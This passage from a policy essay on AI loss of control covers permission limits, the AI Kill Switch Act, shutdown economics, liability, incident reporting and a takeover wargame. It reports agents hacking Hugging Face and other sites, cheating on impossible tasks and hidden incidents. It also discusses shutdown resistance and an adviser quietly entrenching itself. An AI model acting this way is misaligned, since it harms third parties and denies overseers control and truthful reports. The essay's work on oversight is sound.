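In the earlier example, a firm told its office agent to cut costs. The firm could decide that lift safety is too important for the agent to manage. It could then give the agent access to the supplier database but not the payment system, and let it recommend cancellations but not make them. The agent might still form a foolish plan, but it couldn't cancel the lift inspections by itself.

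A limit on an agent's permissions works only if something outside the model enforces it. In July, agents noted that they had no authority to attack Hugging Face and attacked it anyway. So the firm should make the payment system refuse the agent's requests, rather than just tell the agent not to send any. Stix and colleagues also warn that a more advanced system might persuade its users to grant it extra access.

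One classification distinguishes three degrees of lost control. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The distinction is useful because people will soon ignore a government's warnings if it treats every deviation as the start of a catastrophe.

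They expect economic and strategic pressure to lead companies and governments to give AI systems more important jobs and wider access. Eventually, society would enter a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems had, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something went wrong. Solving alignment wouldn't end this state, because an ordinary malfunction could also cause a loss of control. People would have to keep preventing both misalignment and malfunctions indefinitely.

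That is very demanding. If the chance of a disaster were 1% a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%.

Cutting the yearly chance to 0.1% would reduce the total to about 5%. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why someone who takes a state of vulnerability seriously might prefer not to enter it.

Robots could make the problem worse. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that a hostile government or a rogue AI might be able to take over millions of robots through a shared flaw. It recommends building safety in from the start, making robots more specialised, requiring minimum security, and banning some combinations of abilities. A robot that can only vacuum floors is much less useful to an attacker than one that can climb stairs, drive and handle tools, but it is also less useful to its owner. Vermeer and colleagues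 admit that few, if any, comprehensive restrictions would avoid an economic cost.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. bill, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. Lieu and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to be able to stop running the system, cut off its users and shut it down completely, and they would have 15 days to report a serious incident.

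If such an incident occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to comply in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. That might not deter a company earning $100 million a day from the system, although the government could also take the company to court.

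Four kinds of incident would count, as long as they happened outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages a lawful order to shut it down.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

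The last of these definitions is much too broad. A chatbot that has learned to flatter its users might be pursuing an unintended goal, but its developer could still correct it or switch it off. A proportionate response might be mild, but the definition would still give the government a reason to intervene in almost any large AI company.

In other ways, the bill may be too narrow. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether it would cover an incident like the July attack, which began in an internal test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill exempts red-teaming, which it defines as taking place in a controlled environment, and agents inside another company's servers have clearly left one. But it also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, so OpenAI could argue that such an incident is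 exempt.

The revenue rule could cause a similar problem. If each model counts as a separate technology, a new model will have earned nothing in the previous year, so the newest and most capable models would be exempt. The Department of Homeland Security could fix this, because the bill lets it update the definitions.

In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. If Congress doesn't, supporters will have to reintroduce it. They would then have a better chance than most sponsors of failed bills, because Democrats will control the House and Lieu will be the fourth most senior Democrat there.

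### Whether a shutdown could still work

Semafor notes that a capable model might resist a shutdown by copying itself elsewhere, hiding its motives or disabling the switch. A switch that cuts power to the computers doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, so it should work on any copy in the company's own data centres. It can't stop a copy on stolen or rented computers, or a model whose weights anyone can download. A shutdown law therefore works best alongside strong security for model weights, and before any model has escaped.

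Even a perfect switch may become too expensive to use. Suppose that shutting down an AI system costs C, that leaving it on could cause a disaster costing L, and that a shutdown would certainly prevent the disaster. An official who wants to minimise expected losses should order a shutdown when the probability of disaster, p, satisfies

p > C/L.

If L is $100 billion and C is $1 billion, a 1% chance of disaster is enough to justify shutting the system down. If hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on the system and C rises to $50 billion, the official should wait until disaster is more likely than not, and by then the system may have secured its position. Becoming useful enough would protect the system without an attack on the switch, whether or not it had sought that protection.

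The only solution is to keep C low, which means maintaining other ways to do the work. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider the danger to critical infrastructure, and it mentions moving to a backup or an earlier version of the AI as one measure. An earlier version would keep services running, but it might have the same fault if the company trained it in a similar way. RAND's players asked for manual backups, which don't have that problem but need people who still know how to use them.

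### Who should hold the switch

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, wants companies to control the kill switch and told the federal government to stay out of it, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). Companies know their systems best and can act fastest. But they lose money whenever they stop, and OpenAI's record before the July attack shows how easily a company can keep going.

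Government control has its own dangers. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the power to shut down AI systems is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. He also expects companies to do the minimum the law requires instead of competing on safety. Misuse is the more serious worry. A government could threaten to shut down a company that criticised it, and leaders planning a coup could switch off AI systems that their opponents relied on. A coup can succeed in days, possibly before a court overrules the shutdown.

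Without a new law, though, the government may stretch an old one. Ted Lieu's office says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut down two Anthropic models. It seems safer to give the government a narrow shutdown power with published conditions, a duty to report to Congress and a way to challenge its use in court.

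A government order would also be slow. OpenAI took hours to stop the September training run after its own monitoring caught an agent misbehaving. Officials would normally take longer, because they would have to learn of the problem, consult two other parts of government and contact the company. Companies will therefore have to make the first decision, and the government's power will mostly matter when a company refuses to stop.

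### Whether open attacks are the right thing to rehearse

RAND's exercise begins with 26 deaths and ends with AI agents taking over factories. A system good at long-term planning would avoid both. In the takeover Cotra describes, AI systems use force only at the end, so for most of that time no one would have a reason to call an emergency meeting.

The other plans have a similar gap. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their report because its nature is so uncertain. The AI Kill Switch Act covers a system that hides its intentions, but someone would first have to discover that it was hiding them. Limits on access are more useful because they apply even to systems that seem to be behaving well.

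It still makes sense for governments to rehearse for an open attack, in case AI systems act before they are strong enough to win. But governments could also rehearse for a quiet takeover. Groups of players would run a ministry for ten simulated years with an AI adviser. In half of the groups, chosen at random, the adviser would be honest. In the others, it would slowly arrange contracts, appointments and reports so that the ministry could no longer replace it. The players wouldn't know which adviser they had, and at the end of each year they would decide whether to keep it.

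The organisers could then see how often players noticed the dishonest adviser, and whether by that point they could still manage without it. If the groups with an honest adviser raised the alarm equally often, the players' suspicions would be no use as a warning.

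## How to prepare if they will not, and which measures serve every view

People who think AI agents only do what they are told see little value in rehearsing for an AI takeover. They would rather improve security, the law and the tasks agents are given. People who worry most about coups or dependence on AI want to limit whoever commands it and keep the population able to manage without it.

### Setting better tasks

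The July attack began with a badly designed test. Many of the tasks were impossible, and an agent that reported this got the same score as one caught cheating. Developers can check that each task has a solution and give some credit for admitting failure.

The credit for admitting failure has to be fairly small. If solving a task earns 1 mark and admitting failure earns 0.3, cheating earns more on average only if it works more than 30% of the time. But an agent with a 20% chance of solving a hard task honestly would also earn more on average by giving up at once. Penalizing cheating avoids this problem but works only when somebody notices, so developers probably need a mix of credit and penalties.

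Clearer tasks won't prevent every mistake, so a firm would also limit its agents' permissions and enforce those limits from outside the model. Companies can do all this without a theory of what AI wants, but they may not make the effort. OpenAI, for example, restarted its test after two alerts. On this view, liability matters so much because companies may not act without it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

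On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. In his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), Bonta said that "whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple", and that companies shouldn't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards.

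IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains the state's two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting agents into other organisations' systems. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, whose potential harm to the public outweighs its social value. California wants the court to change how OpenAI works, take any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalise each defendant $2,500 per violation.

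OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. If the court counted each one as a single violation by both named defendants, the penalties would come to about

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which OpenAI would hardly notice. But the court could count differently. In a case about surgical mesh, California courts counted each misleading marketing communication, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million. The claim that OpenAI misled the public could therefore cost it much more than the agents' break-ins.

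An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out" the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to the company's stronger safeguards and published reports. He has a point about fairness, since Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Sharing the problem with other companies isn't much of a defence, though. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

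The court doesn't need to decide whether agents have goals of their own. The complaint dismisses stories about "rogue" AI as science fiction but also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

Liability works less well as the possible damage grows. Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and reduces the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It saves society $1 billion on average. But a company worth $100 billion can't pay more than that in damages, so the precaution saves the company only $100 million on average, and the company has a financial reason to skip it. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap between the company's savings and society's. However, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a disaster that would kill everyone, leaving no one to bring a claim.

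### Reporting what went wrong

People outside a company can learn from its mistakes only if they hear about them. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, describes how the company decides which incidents to disclose. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams investigate it and decide whether to publish it.

OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a little investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no deadline, and The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack would have been one of them. The cases outsiders most need to know about could therefore take longest to reach them. Investigators need time to get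 the facts right, but a company can send a short warning before it understands the cause.

A more serious weakness is that the system is voluntary. OpenAI knew its agents had taken over a disused German wiki and chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report cited in NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. The company later said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It acknowledged a break-in at RubyGems, which distributes software packages, only after outsiders reported it.

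No industry-wide standard exists yet. OpenAI hopes its system will be a first step towards one and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

Lawsuits may discourage this kind of openness. California's suit cites incidents that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily, and a lawyer at another company might now advise disclosing less. American aviation has partly solved this problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. The regulator generally doesn't penalise an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A similar rule for AI could exempt companies from fines if they report promptly, penalise those that stay silent, and leave both liable for the damage they cause.

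### How the Morris worm led to emergency response teams

In November 1988, Cornell graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released a program to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread much too fast, and within hours it overwhelmed about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the network. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, administrators and researchers worked through the night to stop it, relying on a few people who happened to have each other's phone numbers.

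Five days later, officials and researchers met to discuss what had happened and concluded that somebody should be in charge next time. This led to the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, which was officially announced five weeks after the worm. It started with four part-time workers, some with no background in security.

Building a wider network of response teams took about 15 years. The teams share sensitive information, so they have to trust people they may never have met, and building that trust proved harder than the technical work. When the Melissa virus spread in 1999, much of the world still had no team for others to call. Europe and the Asia-Pacific region eventually developed their own accreditation and drills.

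This is an encouraging sign that a small team can start work quickly, but an AI team would need access to developers' records, which CERT didn't need. Anyone with an infected computer could study Morris's program. In July, Hugging Face could see traces of the attack, but the agents' reasoning was on OpenAI's computers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI connected it to its own agents three days later, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. A response team with the right to request records from every large developer might have found the source sooner. The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that people will have two decades to build such a system this time.

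### Checks on the people who command AI

A response team can't do much about a president whose AI systems are working as he intends. Davidson and his co-authors fear that loyal AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part in a coup, so the obvious remedy is to divide control over the AI. An army could require people from separate branches to approve the most dangerous orders, let independent auditors check the systems for secret loyalties, and give the legislature access to records of what commanders told the systems to do.

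It could also buy from several companies. Each extra supplier makes it more likely that at least one system has a secret loyalty, but less likely that they all have the same one. Using several suppliers is therefore safer if a coup needs most of the army, but riskier if a few hundred robots in the capital would be enough.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki favour spreading AI widely. "We believe the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed," they wrote, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). They compare AI to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving.

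This is a reasonable answer to the danger of one group having far better AI than everyone else, although it also suits a company that sells AI. It is a weaker answer to terrorism, because measures that protect users from accidents don't protect other people from a user who wants to harm them. Access to a model also doesn't give people control over it. Millions of people can use ChatGPT, but OpenAI can still change or withdraw it.

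### Staying able to manage without AI

In 2015, the US Naval Academy resumed teaching students to navigate by the stars, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. Ships still use satellites every day, and the training is a backup.

Hospitals, banks and ministries could do the same by working without AI for one day a month. They would find out which jobs nobody remembers how to do without it, which RAND's players could not know. Practice would also make an emergency shutdown less disruptive, so officials could order one sooner.

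One day a month is about 5% of working time, and a bank that gave it up alone would lose money to its rivals, so regulators would have to require it of every bank. Even then, it would only partly solve the problem of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and his co-authors worry that governments will stop needing most people, and a few clerks who can still do the accounts by hand don't give everyone else any bargaining power. To have that power, people would need secure votes, a share of the income from AI, and courts that enforce both.

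### Measures and the four views

The table gives a rough judgement of how useful each measure would be if one of the four views turned out to be right.

| Measure | Unintended goals lead to power-seeking | AI rejects authority for its own reasons | Agents only obey | Misuse, concentrated power and dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions and ordinary security | Helps | Helps, but may reduce trust | Helps | Helps |
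| Incident reports and response teams | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Practice at working without AI | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Better tasks and scoring | Helps | Mostly useless | Helps | Useless |
| Liability | Helps before a takeover | Helps before a takeover | Helps | Helps against companies, useless against a dictator |
| Government shutdown power | Helps early | Helps early, but may provoke conflict | Helps a little | Harmful in the wrong hands |
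| International halt | Helps | Helps | Harmful: delays useful AI | Slows a race, but needs intrusive policing |
| Divided control over military AI | Helps a little | Helps a little | Helps a little | Helps |
| Contract rights for AI | Harmful: gives AI resources | Helps | Harmful: confuses responsibility | Harmful: may speed up dependence |
| Wide release of powerful models | Harmful | Harmful | Useless | Helps against a coup, harmful through misuse |

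The views disagree most about giving AI systems contract rights, which Salib and Goldstein propose as a way to make peace more rewarding. The rights could prevent a war if AI systems have goals at odds with people's and would rather trade than fight. But if the systems are only tools, a company could use the rights to shift blame for the damage its product causes onto the product itself.

The first three measures help on every view, so governments can start on them while the debate continues. They may not be enough on any view, and agreeing on them doesn't settle whether to call a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares could support all three and still expect everyone to die without a halt, because they think a superintelligent system would get past any restriction. Someone who expects agents to obey would reply that a halt gives up enormous benefits to prevent something that won't happen.

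### Who can be trusted with a shutdown

Requiring several officials to approve a shutdown makes the power harder to abuse, but also harder to use in a real emergency.

Suppose three officials decide independently whether to approve a shutdown. Each has a 90% chance of approving one in a real emergency and a 5% chance of approving an abusive one.

| Approvals needed | Chance of acting in a real emergency | Chance of an abusive shutdown |
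|---|---|---|
| One | 99.9% | 14.3% |
| Two | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| Three | 72.9% | 0.01% |

Two approvals look like the best compromise. But the calculation fails if a president can dismiss all three officials, because they may then all give in together. At least one should be someone the president can't remove, such as a judge.

### Whether hostility would spoil later cooperation

In Salib and Goldstein's game, people and AI systems trade only if each side is confident enough that the other won't attack. A government that announced plans to destroy AI systems would give them less reason for confidence. Salib and Goldstein also count complete control as an attack, so even strict permissions might qualify.

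This matters only if AI systems have goals that they would defend. Removing the restrictions because they might have such goals would be reckless, but people can cheaply keep some options open. For example, a company can make shutting down a model less final by storing its weights instead of deleting them, as Anthropic has promised to do with the models it releases.

Safety tests create a similar problem. Researchers often give models false information to see how the models behave, as Anthropic did with its fictional firm. A model that learned from this to distrust everything researchers told it would have no reason to believe a sincere offer. Researchers can't really give up these tests, but they could keep one channel free of deception.

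### Blame for the November outages

In mid-November 2026, Microsoft's email stopped working, and all flights in the United States were grounded for more than four hours. Over the next few days, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency also had trouble.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that someone in the technology industry had blamed "SI" for the recent outages. "SI" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, though many people took it to mean superintelligence. According to Mullin's full remarks, in PJ Media's *DHS Secretary Mullin’s Theory About the Recent Outages Is Kind of Unsettling* (2026), the theory was that AI tools were rewriting code on old systems that couldn't keep up. Mullin also said that the failures were unrelated and that he was 98% sure no foreign adversary was attacking.

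The explanations since then have been ordinary. IBTimes UK reports that the flight stoppage was linked to the installation of a router and that JPMorgan Chase found a software bug. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reports that Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix and ruled out AI agents. Apple blamed an internal update, and the National Security Agency's network went down during routine maintenance.

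Some people still suspected that the failures had a common cause. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, said a coincidence was "statistically improbable" in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who counted six failures in a week, thought a common agent was very unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

Whether six failures in a week are surprising depends on how many there usually are. If organisations this prominent have an average of two independent outages a week, the chance of six or more in a given week is only 1.7%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 58%. If the average is one outage a week, the yearly chance falls to 3%. To support the claim, Marlin needs a figure for the normal rate. People also notice small failures more readily after a big one.

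AI may have contributed indirectly. Senator Mark Warner said it is finding flaws in so many systems that organisations feel pressure to repair them all at once. Careful, gradual updates would cause fewer outages but leave the flaws open to criminals and AI agents for longer. Updating gradually and repairing flaws quickly are both sensible precautions, but they conflict here, and neither has to do with an AI rebellion.

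A hunt for rebel AI would have made things worse if engineers had looked for it instead of checking routers. It could also have led to a shutdown, since the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary order one, and that same official had repeated an unnamed contact's theory on television. Requiring officials to publish their evidence soon after a shutdown would help, as would independent investigators like those who examine air crashes. The investigators could find a faulty router or a hostile agent without deciding in advance which to look for.

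### Whether expecting a rebellion makes one likelier

Stories in which AI turns on humanity could make models behave worse, and Cameron Tice and colleagues measured this effect in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four language models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The first model learned from ordinary text. For the second, the researchers replaced about 9% of the main training text to remove most discussion of AI, along with fiction about hostile machines such as HAL 9000. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented articles, stories and research papers, which made up about 1% of their training. AI systems behaved badly in one model's invented documents and well in the other's.

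The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions as an AI assistant in each of 4,174 situations. In one, the model had to design its successor, and could either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The invented documents covered 2,671 of the situations but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

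| Text about AI | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The stories about bad AI had a small effect, and none on situations they didn't cover. Choosing at random would give 50%, so a score of 51% doesn't suggest a model determined to rebel, although firm choices in opposite directions can also average out to about 50%. The stories about good AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to new situations.

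Most of that benefit lasted. After the same post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the one trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. Even the model trained on bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to correct in post-training when a model has seen a lot of it. But when they added the bad examples only towards the end of the main training, some of the harm lasted.

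These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and they answered multiple-choice questions instead of working as agents. The researchers trained each version only once and didn't use the kind of task-based training that probably shaped the July agents. The good examples also did not prevent the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training on bad material. The study therefore shows that stories can influence a model's choices, but not that stories could cause or prevent a real rebellion.

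The finding gives people little reason to stop discussing the danger, because many of the good documents discuss it openly, describing an AI system that considers doing something harmful and decides against it. Developers could add similar text to their own training. Adding it caused a modest drop of two to four percentage points in the models' average scores on tests of general ability.

But they would need to choose the examples carefully. In the question about the successor, the good choice is to do as the developers wish, but a model that had learned only from stories of loyal machines might be very useful to someone planning a coup. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that people could use any method of shaping a model's values to give it bad ones. Some of the stories should be about a robot that refuses to fire on a parliament and then lets its operators switch it off.
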